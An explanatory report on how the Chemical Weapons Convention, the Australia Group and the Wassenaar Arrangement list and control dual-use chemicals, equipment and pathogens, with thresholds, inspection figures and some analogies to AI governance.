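# Dual-use control lists: how three international regimes separate dangerous items from open trade

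## What control lists are and where the three systems came from

A control list is a published list of items that companies may not freely export, must declare to their government, or, in a few cases, may not make at all. Most entries are dual-use items, meaning goods, materials, software or know-how with both civilian and weapons uses. Nearly everything traded internationally is unlisted and crosses borders with ordinary customs paperwork.

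One version of a product can be controlled while another is not. In the mid-1990s the American company Netscape made two versions of its web browser with different strengths of encryption, the scrambling that keeps a credit card number private on its way to an online shop. The international version used 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion (2^40), few enough for the computers of the day to try them all. The American version used 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3 × 10^38, far too many to try. Americans could buy the stronger version freely, but to sell it abroad Netscape needed an export licence, which is a government's permission for a particular export of a controlled item. American law had classed strong encryption as a munition, on the argument, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts, that adversaries would otherwise gain secure communications. Key length was the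 technical parameter in this case, meaning the measurable property that decides whether an item falls on the list.

A licence application states the item, the recipient, the end user and the intended end use, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in governance. Officials then judge the risk of diversion, in which a legally sold item passes to a forbidden user or use. Exports also include software and know-how that leave a country by download, email, remote access or teaching, which specialists call intangible transfers. Under the "deemed export" rule in the United States, a company needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this rule among its precedents.

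No list can name everything a weapons programme might want to buy. Most systems therefore add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter or the government knows or suspects that it is meant for weapons or a dangerous recipient. For example, an ordinary office computer normally needs no licence, but it does if the seller learns that it is going to a laboratory that makes biological weapons. Catch-alls matter most where technology is still developing. Kolja Brockmann (2025) notes in *The Australia Group at 40* that many governments would rather rely on them, and on talking to companies and scientists, than rush to list a technology whose defining properties are still changing.

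### Strict control over a few domains

Lists like these place a few dangerous, named areas of technology under strict common control and leave the rest open, an arrangement that can be called partitioned governance. The natural candidates for control are offence-dominant technologies, with which attacking is much easier or cheaper than defending. A contagious pathogen is the usual example, since one small group could release it and a whole health system would have to respond. Encryption is a poor candidate because it mostly protects the people who use it.

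The case for separating dangerous items from open trade rests largely on the drawbacks of the alternatives. If everyone may have a technology that favours attack over defence, safety depends on deterrence, which breaks down as the number of armed actors grows. A forum post on AI, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, concludes from this that monopoly control is the only reasonable option. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that protection against every possible discovery of this kind would require real-time surveillance of everybody and a form of global governance able to compel any state. But it also allows that targeted measures can give partial protection against a limited set of dangers. For instance, a society could leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone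 buy a machine that does it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is far more suspicious of central power. His *d/acc* (2025) argues that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and that the central authority is often itself the source of risk. Yet if AI became dangerous quickly and liability rules were not enough, he would accept a control on industrial-scale AI hardware that deliberately exempts consumer laptops. On this view, a short control list can provide some safety without most people noticing the restrictions.

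The main doubt about these controls is whether they can keep restricted items from spreading. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even then, they argue, the effort took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. Bostrom concedes that restricting materials does nothing once the ingredients are everywhere, as in his thought experiment of a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that controls can also weaken over time. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept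 shrinking. Officials could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive and work less well. She thinks AI behaves like this because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches it.

Encryption is the doubters' best historical case. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and protesters printed the source code of one algorithm on T-shirts. The U.S. government criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and the executive branch then largely rolled back the restrictions by 2000, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

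It is less clear how far that experience applies to other items. Encryption was close to the worst possible candidate for a control list because copies cost almost nothing, the knowledge was already public, and civilian demand was enormous. A tonne of an industrial chemical has to be made in a plant and shipped. Encryption therefore seems to be good evidence against controls on widely shared software, but rather weak evidence against controls on chemicals or heavy equipment. Living organisms are probably somewhere in between, since a small sample can grow into a large one. The doubters also don't dismiss temporary controls. Toner favours limited, targeted delays that give defenders time to prepare, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Buterin regards his own hardware control as a stopgap because he thinks that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

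### Four decades of lists

The three systems grew out of separate emergencies, the first of them early in the Cold War. From 1950 the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, kept militarily useful technology from communist states. It had no treaty or charter. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, CoCom had 17 members by the end and a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. Its lists covered munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and any member could veto a change to them.

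CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Its members kept their restrictions in place while they negotiated a successor. In December 1995, they and other governments, including Russia, agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after a Dutch town near The Hague. The new body took over CoCom's munitions list and replaced the industrial list with a narrower one of dual-use technology. The atomic energy list went to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a separate body of exporting countries. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of conventional arms and the technology behind them, rather than to restrict exports to a named adversary. Each government decides for itself which exports to license, and NTI points out that members may therefore apply the same list in increasingly different ways.

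Controls on chemicals developed differently. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and had obtained at least some of the precursors (the chemicals used to make the weapon agents) through legitimate trade. Several governments responded with export controls on particular chemicals. According to the Australia Group's published history, these controls differed from country to country, and buyers soon tried to get around them. Australia proposed that the governments concerned meet to align their rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985 for what became the first meeting of the Australia Group.

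NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* describes a 1989 "warning list" of 50 dual-use chemicals that the Group only suggested its members control. By 1991 members had agreed to control all 50, and that year they added organisms and manufacturing equipment after signs that dual-use materials were reaching biological weapons programmes. Under the Group's principles, its measures should hinder the making of weapons, be practical to run, and not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes. In practice, according to NTI, a government refuses an export only when it has a particular concern about diversion to chemical or biological weapons.

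Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating an outright ban. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy the ones they have. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most of what members must declare and open to inspection depends on three annexed lists of chemicals, called schedules, but the ban itself can also cover toxic chemicals that are on none of them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has neither a list of organisms nor an inspectorate, so much of the practical guidance for exporters on which organisms are of concern comes from the Australia Group's lists.

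| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Australia Group | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding treaty | Informal group, no legal obligations | Voluntary arrangement, no treaty |
| Members | 193 states | 42 states and the European Union | 42 states |
| What is listed | Toxic chemicals and precursors, in three schedules | Precursors; chemical equipment; biological equipment; human and animal pathogens and toxins; plant pathogens | Conventional arms; dual-use goods, software and technology |
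| Who inspects | OPCW inspectors | No international inspectors; national licensing and customs officers | No international inspectors; national licensing and customs officers |
| How decisions are made | Schedule changes pass if no member objects; after an objection, the conference of members decides, if necessary by a two-thirds vote | Consensus | Consensus |

The systems differ most in whom they bind. The Convention puts the same prohibition on every member, whether it buys or sells chemicals. The Australia Group and Wassenaar are groups of suppliers that restrict what they sell to everyone else. Buterin objects that export controls rest on the assumption that one's own side can be trusted and the other cannot, and he would rather limit everyone equally. China belongs to the Convention but to neither supplier group. Russia belongs to the Convention and Wassenaar but not to the Australia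 Group.

The clubs also have few ways to enforce their members' commitments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classes Wassenaar as soft law, which works through transparency, peer pressure and shared norms. The Australia Group asks somewhat more of its members. Under its "no undercut" policy, if one member has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. Without a rule like this, the strictest government's refusals would mainly shift sales to other countries.

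The Convention and the Australia Group are better tests of partitioned governance than Wassenaar. They come fairly close to the idea because they set strict rules for chemical and biological weapons, which nearly every government condemns. Wassenaar's dual-use list covers electronics, sensors, machine tools and much else, and it includes items because they give armies an advantage, whether or not they favour the attacker. If Wassenaar works poorly, the breadth of its list may be as much the reason as any flaw in partition.

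### A duty for every state

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states, including those outside the three systems, to maintain effective export controls over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Brockmann describes it as the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export control systems. The resolution is aimed mainly at terrorists and other non-state groups. It does not cover conventional arms, so it does not directly support controls on most of the items Wassenaar lists.

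The resolution has no control list of its own. It refers to items that existing treaties and arrangements cover, or that states put on their national lists. A government that takes the duty seriously will therefore usually borrow from existing lists, and Brockmann calls the Australia Group's lists de facto international standards. Some governments borrow less because they think biosafety rules and limited trade controls on the Convention's scheduled chemicals and certain viruses and toxins already meet their obligations, and they see little benefit in going further.

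As a result, many states are legally required to control exports but have no vote on the lists that usually define what they must control. The Australia Group has admitted only two new participants since 2007, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018. In 2014 it began letting states outside the group formally adopt its guidelines and lists, but by mid-2025 only Kazakhstan had done so. China has used resentment over the lack of a vote to secure three UN General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which developing states have used to criticise the supplier groups.

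## How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals

The Convention's ban covers many chemicals outside its three schedules. The schedules, together with a rule for other organic chemicals, determine what members must report to the OPCW and which plants its inspectors routinely visit.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Every toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military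 uses that do not rely on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

None of the schedules includes chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water and the chemical industry uses in enormous amounts. A waterworks may store ten tonnes of it, because the purpose is peaceful and the amount is reasonable for a city's water supply. If a militia steals one cylinder to gas a village, the cylinder becomes a chemical weapon before any gas is released. Member governments must make such conduct a crime for everyone on their territory. The use of chlorine in Syria's civil war therefore violated the Convention just as the use of sarin did, although only sarin is on the schedules.

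The rule on tear gas depends even more clearly on purpose. The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that quickly causes irritation or disabling effects which soon wear off. Police may use one on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 two laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front line in Ukraine. A police force could have held the same substance lawfully, and 137 members have declared that they possess riot control agents.

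The criterion also covers things that a list of banned substances would miss. A drum of poison can be a chemical weapon even without a shell or bomb to carry it. A newly invented agent is banned from the day someone makes it as a weapon, even if no schedule covers it. The definition of a chemical weapons factory also covers equipment for making an unlisted chemical if that chemical could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned.

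Intent is hard to prove, though, and the test of types and quantities helps with some chemicals much more than others. There is no innocent explanation for a laboratory holding half a tonne of nerve agent, while a country with half a million tonnes of chlorine probably has a chemical industry that uses it. For chemicals like chlorine, an outsider may have little evidence of intent until an insider reveals it or someone uses the weapon.

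The schedules partly make up for this, because inspectors can check whether a plant has crossed a threshold without first establishing what its owner intends. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains them, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. If the drafters leave a dangerous chemical off, nobody routinely looks for it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

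### Danger weighed against commerce

The Annex gives guidelines for placing a chemical in one of the schedules, all based on both how dangerous the chemical is and how much it is used for civilian purposes.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use. A chemical is a candidate if some state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. So is one that poses a high risk because its structure and likely properties closely resemble those of a chemical already in Schedule 1, because its toxicity and other properties would suit a weapon, or because it is a precursor for the last step in making a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 includes sarin, the mustard gases and the plant toxin ricin.

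Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities but that pose a significant risk, either because they are toxic enough to serve as weapons or because they are important precursors. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in large quantities and that have been weapons, could be weapons or are important precursors. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes Schedule 3 chemicals as having "significant legitimate uses".

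A chemical's schedule number is a poor guide to how deadly it is. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need large amounts of it. UK government guidance (2016) describes the three schedules as "roughly based" on commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. The convention's guidelines list factors for governments to consider, without scores or weights, so two honest experts could place the same chemical in different schedules.

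Chlorine seems to fit the guidelines for Schedule 3, since armies have used it as a weapon and industry makes it in bulk, but it is not listed. The most likely reason is that listing it would have produced a lot of paperwork about ordinary chlorine plants and very little information about weapons. If so, the drafters considered how useful an inspection would be as well as how dangerous the chemical is.

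The Convention's strictest rules cover chemicals that almost no company has a commercial stake in, which helps explain why governments could accept them. The rules loosen quickly as civilian use grows, even for chemicals with a long record of killing people. The Convention is therefore an encouraging but limited example for partitioned governance.

### The thresholds

The treaty states most of its thresholds as amounts per year. A declaration is a report that a company files with its government, which passes it to the OPCW.

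| | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible | Exports to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production facilities, except laboratories making under 100 g for research or medicine | The same facilities | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | Forbidden since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
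| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in all, or above 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes in all, or above 200 tonnes of one that contains those elements | No specific rule |

Schedule 1 is the only schedule that limits how much a country may hold. A member may have no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks, and not for ordinary industrial purposes.

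Most permitted production must take place at one small government-approved facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. A second site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. Other approved sites may each make up to 10 kg a year for research or medicine, and laboratories making less than 100 g for those purposes need not declare anything. Inspectors visit the declared facilities and may install monitoring instruments.

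Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. Members made one exception in 1999, for the toxin saxitoxin. Saxitoxin shipments of five milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes need notification only by the time of transfer.

Schedule 2 has three sets of thresholds because its chemicals differ so much in danger. The lowest, 1 kg for declaration and 10 kg for inspection, applies only to the incapacitating agent BZ. The other toxic chemicals in the schedule have thresholds of 100 kg and one tonne, and the precursors have thresholds of one tonne and ten tonnes. These amounts cover processing and consumption as well as production, so a factory that buys a Schedule 2 chemical and turns it into something else may have to declare it. The thresholds apply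 to each of the previous three calendar years and to the amount expected in the next, so a plant that exceeded one in a single year is still covered the year after.

For Schedule 3, only production counts towards the site thresholds, so a company that buys phosgene and uses it up files no declaration as a Schedule 3 producer. Inspections are also lighter than for Schedule 2. A Schedule 2 inspection can last up to 96 hours, with at least 48 hours' notice, and how often inspectors return depends on the risk they found on the first visit. A Schedule 3 inspection can last up to 24 hours, with at least 120 hours' notice, and the OPCW chooses sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant.

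The last row of the table covers discrete organic chemicals (roughly, individual carbon compounds) that no schedule names. Those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold because these elements occur in many known weapon agents. According to the British guidance, plants that make discrete organic chemicals are included because their equipment is versatile. A plant that makes an unlisted pesticide this year might be able to make something else next year. The rules deliberately exempt sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention notes that metal carbonates and the oxides and sulphides of carbon do not count as discrete organic chemicals.

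These rules don't cover chlorine either, because it contains no carbon. A plant that makes only chlorine has nothing to declare and will never be selected in the random draw for inspection. The OPCW could inspect such a plant through a challenge inspection, in which one member accuses another of a violation and asks for inspectors to visit a particular site. The inspected country must provide some access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. No member requested a challenge inspection in 2024.

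The treaty also limits how many random inspections a country can receive each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other organic chemical plants combined, the maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. Countries with more sites can therefore have a smaller share of them inspected. A country with 100 sites can receive eight inspections, which cover at most 8 per cent of its sites. The limit of 20 applies from 340 sites upwards, so a country with 1,000 sites can have at most 2 per cent of them inspected.

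### One plant at three sizes

Triethanolamine is an ingredient in many cosmetics, but the convention lists it in Schedule 3 because it is also a chemical weapons precursor.

At 20 tonnes a year, the factory is below the 30-tonne threshold, so it files no site declaration and the OPCW cannot pick it for a routine inspection. Only the rule on exports still affects it. If it sells to a country outside the Convention, its government must obtain a certificate from the recipient government stating the quantity, the end use and the end user's name and address. In the certificate, the recipient government must also promise that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. The treaty text sets no minimum tonnage for this requirement.

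The threshold applies to the whole site, so an owner cannot avoid a declaration by spreading production over several buildings. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that expect to make 10, 5 and 6 tonnes of the same chemical. The total is 21 tonnes, so the site does not have to declare. If each plant expected to make 12 tonnes, the total would be 36 and the site would have to declare.

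At 100 tonnes, the factory still faces no routine inspection, but it must file two declarations for each year of production. The first, due at least 60 days before the year begins, covers what it expects to make. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, covers what it made. If an unexpected large order takes a small factory over the threshold mid-year, the factory must declare the extra production at least five days before starting it. A declaration includes the factory's owner, location and main activities, and the purpose of the production, but gives the amount only as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes.

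A factory that makes 300 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical declares production in the range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes and is eligible for random inspection. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites large enough to be eligible, or about one in 37. At a selected factory, inspectors check that activities match the declaration and, above all, that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

Inspectors cannot account for every tonne of triethanolamine, because factories declare their production only as a range, which protects commercial secrets. A factory that made 900 tonnes and diverted 100 of them could truthfully declare the same range as one that made 300 and diverted nothing, so the production figures can reveal only very large diversions. The system is better at detecting the wrong equipment or the wrong chemical at a plant than at detecting that some of a declared chemical is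 missing.

### Mixtures and families

Companies generally need not declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, such as shampoo with a little triethanolamine. They must declare such a mixture only if the chemical is easy enough to recover, and its total weight large enough, to pose a risk to the Convention's purpose. The treaty does not fix a percentage and leaves the details to guidelines that the conference of members approves. The exemption matters more for Schedule 2 chemicals, because blending one into a product counts as processing, which can require a declaration. For Schedule 3 chemicals such as triethanolamine, site declarations cover only production, so a cosmetics company that buys triethanolamine and stirs it into a cream does not have to make one.

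A single entry can also cover many chemicals. Some entries name one substance, while others describe a family, usually as a fixed molecular core with places where different alkyl groups (chains of carbon and hydrogen) can attach. If a family entry lists the groups that can fill two places, every combination counts as listed unless the Annex explicitly exempts it. With four groups, one entry covers 4 × 5 / 2 = 10 chemicals if the two places are interchangeable and 4 × 4 = 16 if they are not.

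The schedules have fewer than 50 numbered entries, but some entries cover whole families of chemicals. The OPCW's handbook for looking up chemicals lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that members declared between 1997 and the end of 2023, including 84 newly added to Schedule 1, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The only additions to the schedules so far, which members agreed in 2019, were three families and one individual chemical, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

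A family entry makes evasion harder, since a molecule with one changed side chain may still belong to the family. It can also cover molecules that nobody has ever made. However, it is harder to apply. A customs officer can look up a single substance by its registry number, but it takes a chemist to work out whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a family. A molecule just outside the family is unscheduled even if it is equally poisonous. The general-purpose criterion still forbids it as a weapon, but the schedule's declaration and inspection rules do not apply to it.

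### What the declarations reveal

At the end of 2024, members had 5,502 declarable facilities in 80 countries, and 5,072 of those facilities were large enough for inspection. Of the total, 4,617 (about 84 per cent) were plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. Only 28 facilities handled Schedule 1 chemicals.

The OPCW inspected 200 of these industrial facilities in 2024, at rates that broadly follow the order of the schedules.

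| | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

In each year from 2015 to 2019, the figure was 241. It fell to about 80 in the first two years of the pandemic and has not fully recovered. A lack of money may now be keeping it down. Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in November, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid.

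The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" in 2024, but 11 of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 inspections they recommended adding information to the declarations, and three sites turned out not to qualify for inspection because of errors in their declarations. Teams took and analysed samples in only six inspections. These results are decent evidence that declared plants are mostly doing what their owners report. They are much weaker evidence about secret weapons programmes, since a government that wanted to hide one would be unlikely to put it in a declared plant.

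Members' records of trade in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals often don't match. Each member reports how much of each chemical it imported from and exported to every other country, so the OPCW can compare the two sides. In their declarations for 2023, members reported 1,613 transfers of these chemicals to one another. Of these, 807 involved quantities above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those (70 per cent) had discrepancies, involving 89 countries.

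The 567 discrepancies could have ordinary causes and should not be read as 567 missing cargoes. The OPCW's report does not break them down by cause or tonnage. Suppose an exporter ships 50 tonnes on 20 December and the cargo arrives on 10 January. If one government counts it on departure and the other on arrival, a single lawful sale can produce a mismatch in two successive years. Mismatches could also occur when one government treats a product as an exempt mixture and the other does not, or when goods pass through a third country. Import figures for Schedule 3 chemicals are also harder for governments to collect, because the treaty requires site declarations only from producers and the figures have to come from traders or customs.

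The mismatches show that comparing declarations is, for now, a weak test for diversion. Seven in ten of the larger transfers fail to match, so a mismatch caused by theft does not stand out. The OPCW follows up with the governments concerned, but the list of mismatches is very long.

Schedule 1 trade is much better documented. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and for 28 of them both the sender and the recipient had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. Advance notice from both sides probably helps, although 29 transfers are also far easier to track than the 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that 124 countries traded that year. Requiring 30 days' notice for every Schedule 3 shipment would heavily burden ordinary commerce, which the Convention obliges its members to avoid hampering.

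When a member exports to a country outside the Convention, only the exporter declares the sale, so the OPCW has no importer's declaration to compare it with. In 2023, seven members declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries. The main safeguard in those cases is the recipient government's promise on the end-use certificate.

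## How the Australia Group lists chemicals, organisms and equipment

Members of the Australia Group control exports of chemicals, bacteria, viruses, and the reactors and pumps that a chemical plant needs. They do this through five common control lists, which each government writes into its own law. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention name only chemicals.

| List | Current version | Contents |
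|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors | October 2025 | 91 chemicals |
| Chemical manufacturing equipment | March 2026 | 9 kinds of equipment, plus toxic gas monitors |
| Biological equipment | October 2025 | 11 kinds of equipment |
| Human and animal pathogens and toxins | March 2026 | 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins, 2 for fungi |
| Plant pathogens | November 2022 | 11 fungi, 5 bacteria, 2 viruses |

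These lists apply only to exports. The Group does not require declarations or inspections for making, using or selling a listed item within a country.

### Ninety-one precursors

The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) lists 91 chemicals, up from 50 in 1991. Forty of them are also on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (3 in Schedule 1, 25 in Schedule 2 and 12 in Schedule 3). The other 51, or 56 per cent, are on no schedule.

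Triethanolamine, a cosmetics ingredient, is on both the Australia Group's list and Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its hydrochloride salt is only on the Group's list. If a factory in a Group member country sells either one to a buyer in another country that belongs to the Convention, the Convention requires no end-use certificate, but the Group's rules require a licence.

Many of the 51 have large civilian markets. Sodium fluoride goes into toothpaste, and gold mines use sodium cyanide. As with chlorine, inspecting every plant that makes such chemicals would mostly reveal ordinary business. Export licensing is less burdensome than inspection, which probably helps explain why the Group could list chemicals that the Convention's drafters left out. Some scheduled precursors also have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, in Schedule 2, is a common ink solvent, according to ASNO, Australia's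 safeguards and non-proliferation office.

Governments also have to decide when a product that contains a listed chemical counts as that chemical. In the United States, a product normally counts if the chemical makes up at least 30 per cent of its weight, under *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export licensing agency. Weaker mixtures fall under separate entries with their own requirements, and exporters may not add an ingredient just to get around the rules. Consumer goods packaged for retail sale are exempt if the chemical is a normal ingredient, so toothpaste, for example, needs no licence under this entry.

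The Group names chemicals one by one, whereas the Convention often describes a whole family in one entry. Seventeen consecutive entries on the Group's list are close relatives that differ only in the size and arrangement of their carbon groups. Naming each chemical makes the list longer but easier for customs officers to use. Each entry has a registry number, but a listed chemical is still controlled in forms that have a different number.

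The list covers precursors but not toxic agents, so chloropicrin is not among its 91 chemicals. Farmers use chloropicrin as a fumigant, armies used it as a choking agent in the First World War, and it is in Schedule 3 of the Convention. In June 2026 the Australia Group (2026) expressed grave concern about its alleged use against Ukraine and called on all countries to control its export strictly. Because the Group's own list omits chloropicrin, members have to control it through their Convention rules or national measures.

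### Where a reactor crosses the line

No name separates a worrying reactor from an ordinary one, so the equipment lists rely on technical parameters. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) sets two tests for a reaction vessel, and a vessel must meet both. Its total internal volume must be more than 100 litres and less than 20,000. In addition, every surface that touches the chemicals must consist of a listed material:

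- nickel, or an alloy with more than 40 per cent nickel
- an alloy with more than 25 per cent nickel and 20 per cent chromium
- a fluoropolymer (a plastic rich in fluorine)
- glass, including a glass lining
- tantalum, titanium, zirconium or niobium, or an alloy of one of them

A 500-litre glass-lined reactor meets both tests and needs a licence. A reactor of the same size made of ordinary stainless steel does not, though it might look the same from outside, because the most common grade has only about 18 per cent chromium and 8 to 10 per cent nickel. Glass-lined reactors of 80 litres and 25,000 litres are also unlisted because they fall outside the size limits. The lower limit keeps most laboratory glassware off the list, and the upper limit presumably excludes the largest vessels used in bulk industry, although storage tanks made of the same materials have no upper limit.

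The listed materials resist corrosion, which is useful to many legitimate companies. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), an unofficial guide for licensing and customs officers, names drug makers, fine chemical companies and plants that handle acids among the users of such reactors. Most buyers of a listed reactor are therefore likely to be harmless. Officials can use the parameters only to identify which sales to review, and must then judge the buyer.

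The list needs precise wording to settle disputes about borderline equipment. A vessel is covered only if every surface is made of a listed material. A rubber gasket would therefore exempt it, so the list disregards replaceable gaskets, seals and screws. The list also covers toxic gas monitors that can detect chemical agents or listed precursors below 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, but members judged instruments near that threshold differently. In 2023 they agreed to define the detection limit as the lowest concentration that gives a signal more than three times the standard deviation of the instrument's readings on a blank sample. If that standard deviation is equivalent to 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre, the detection limit is about 0.15 and the monitor is listed. If it is equivalent to 0.12 milligrams, the detection limit is about 0.36 and the monitor is not listed.

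Some parts have their own entries. The agitator that stirs a listed reactor needs a licence when sold separately, and so do its blades and shaft if they are made of listed materials, but its motor does not. Under a broader rule, an unlisted machine needs a licence if listed components are its "principal element" and a buyer could feasibly remove them or use them for something else. The rule sets no percentage threshold, and officials weigh the quantity, value and technological know-how involved.

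Suppose a company exports a €2 million cooling system containing one listed pump worth €10,000. The pump is a minor part, so the system probably needs no licence. If the company instead bolts six such pumps to a cheap steel frame and sells the result as a cooling system, the customer is plainly buying the pumps, and the sale needs a licence.

Controls on whole plants are stricter. Members are supposed to control a plant if it was designed to produce a chemical weapons agent or a listed precursor, even if none of its vessels is large enough to be listed. This rule depends on the plant's purpose, much like the Convention's general-purpose criterion. The list exempts equipment specially designed for civil uses such as food processing or water purification, but only if its design also makes it unsuitable for weapons agents and listed precursors.

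The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) works in much the same way. It controls fermenters (tanks for growing micro-organisms and cells) that hold 20 litres or more, a fifth of the threshold for chemical reactors. Smaller fermenters need no licence, but the Group's experts want governments to alert industry to them, especially to orders that add up to a large capacity.

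A parameter can also tie an entry to one generation of machines. The entry for centrifugal separators, which can separate cells from liquid, used to cover only machines with polished stainless steel or titanium parts that could be sterilised with steam. Drug makers then began to buy separators with disposable parts, which the entry did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that the Group judged their potential for abuse to be comparable and extended the entry in 2024.

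### Organisms, toxins and crop diseases

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) includes the smallpox virus, the Ebola viruses and the anthrax bacterium. It also includes viruses that mainly threaten livestock, such as those that cause foot-and-mouth disease and African swine fever. The group's *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022) covers 18 organisms that attack crops, including the fungi that cause rice blast and wheat stem rust.

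A minimum quantity would make little sense for organisms, because they multiply, and the list sets none. It controls an organism as an isolated live culture or in material deliberately contaminated with it, so the controls don't cover infected travellers. Authorised vaccines are exempt, as are packaged, approved medicines containing botulinum neurotoxin, which is one of the most poisonous substances known and is widely used to treat wrinkles.

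The list also covers genetic material, including any gene specific to a listed virus. A gene from a bacterium or fungus counts only if it is a significant hazard in itself or could make another organism more dangerous. Dead organisms can also count if somebody has prepared them so that laboratories can recover their genetic material. Exporters can therefore need a permit even for very small shipments that would be of little use to a weapons programme. Defence Export Controls' *Permit for the Export of Goods* (2026), an Australian licence for material from the national animal disease laboratory, includes 0.01 litre (about two teaspoons) of inactivated serum for work on bird flu.

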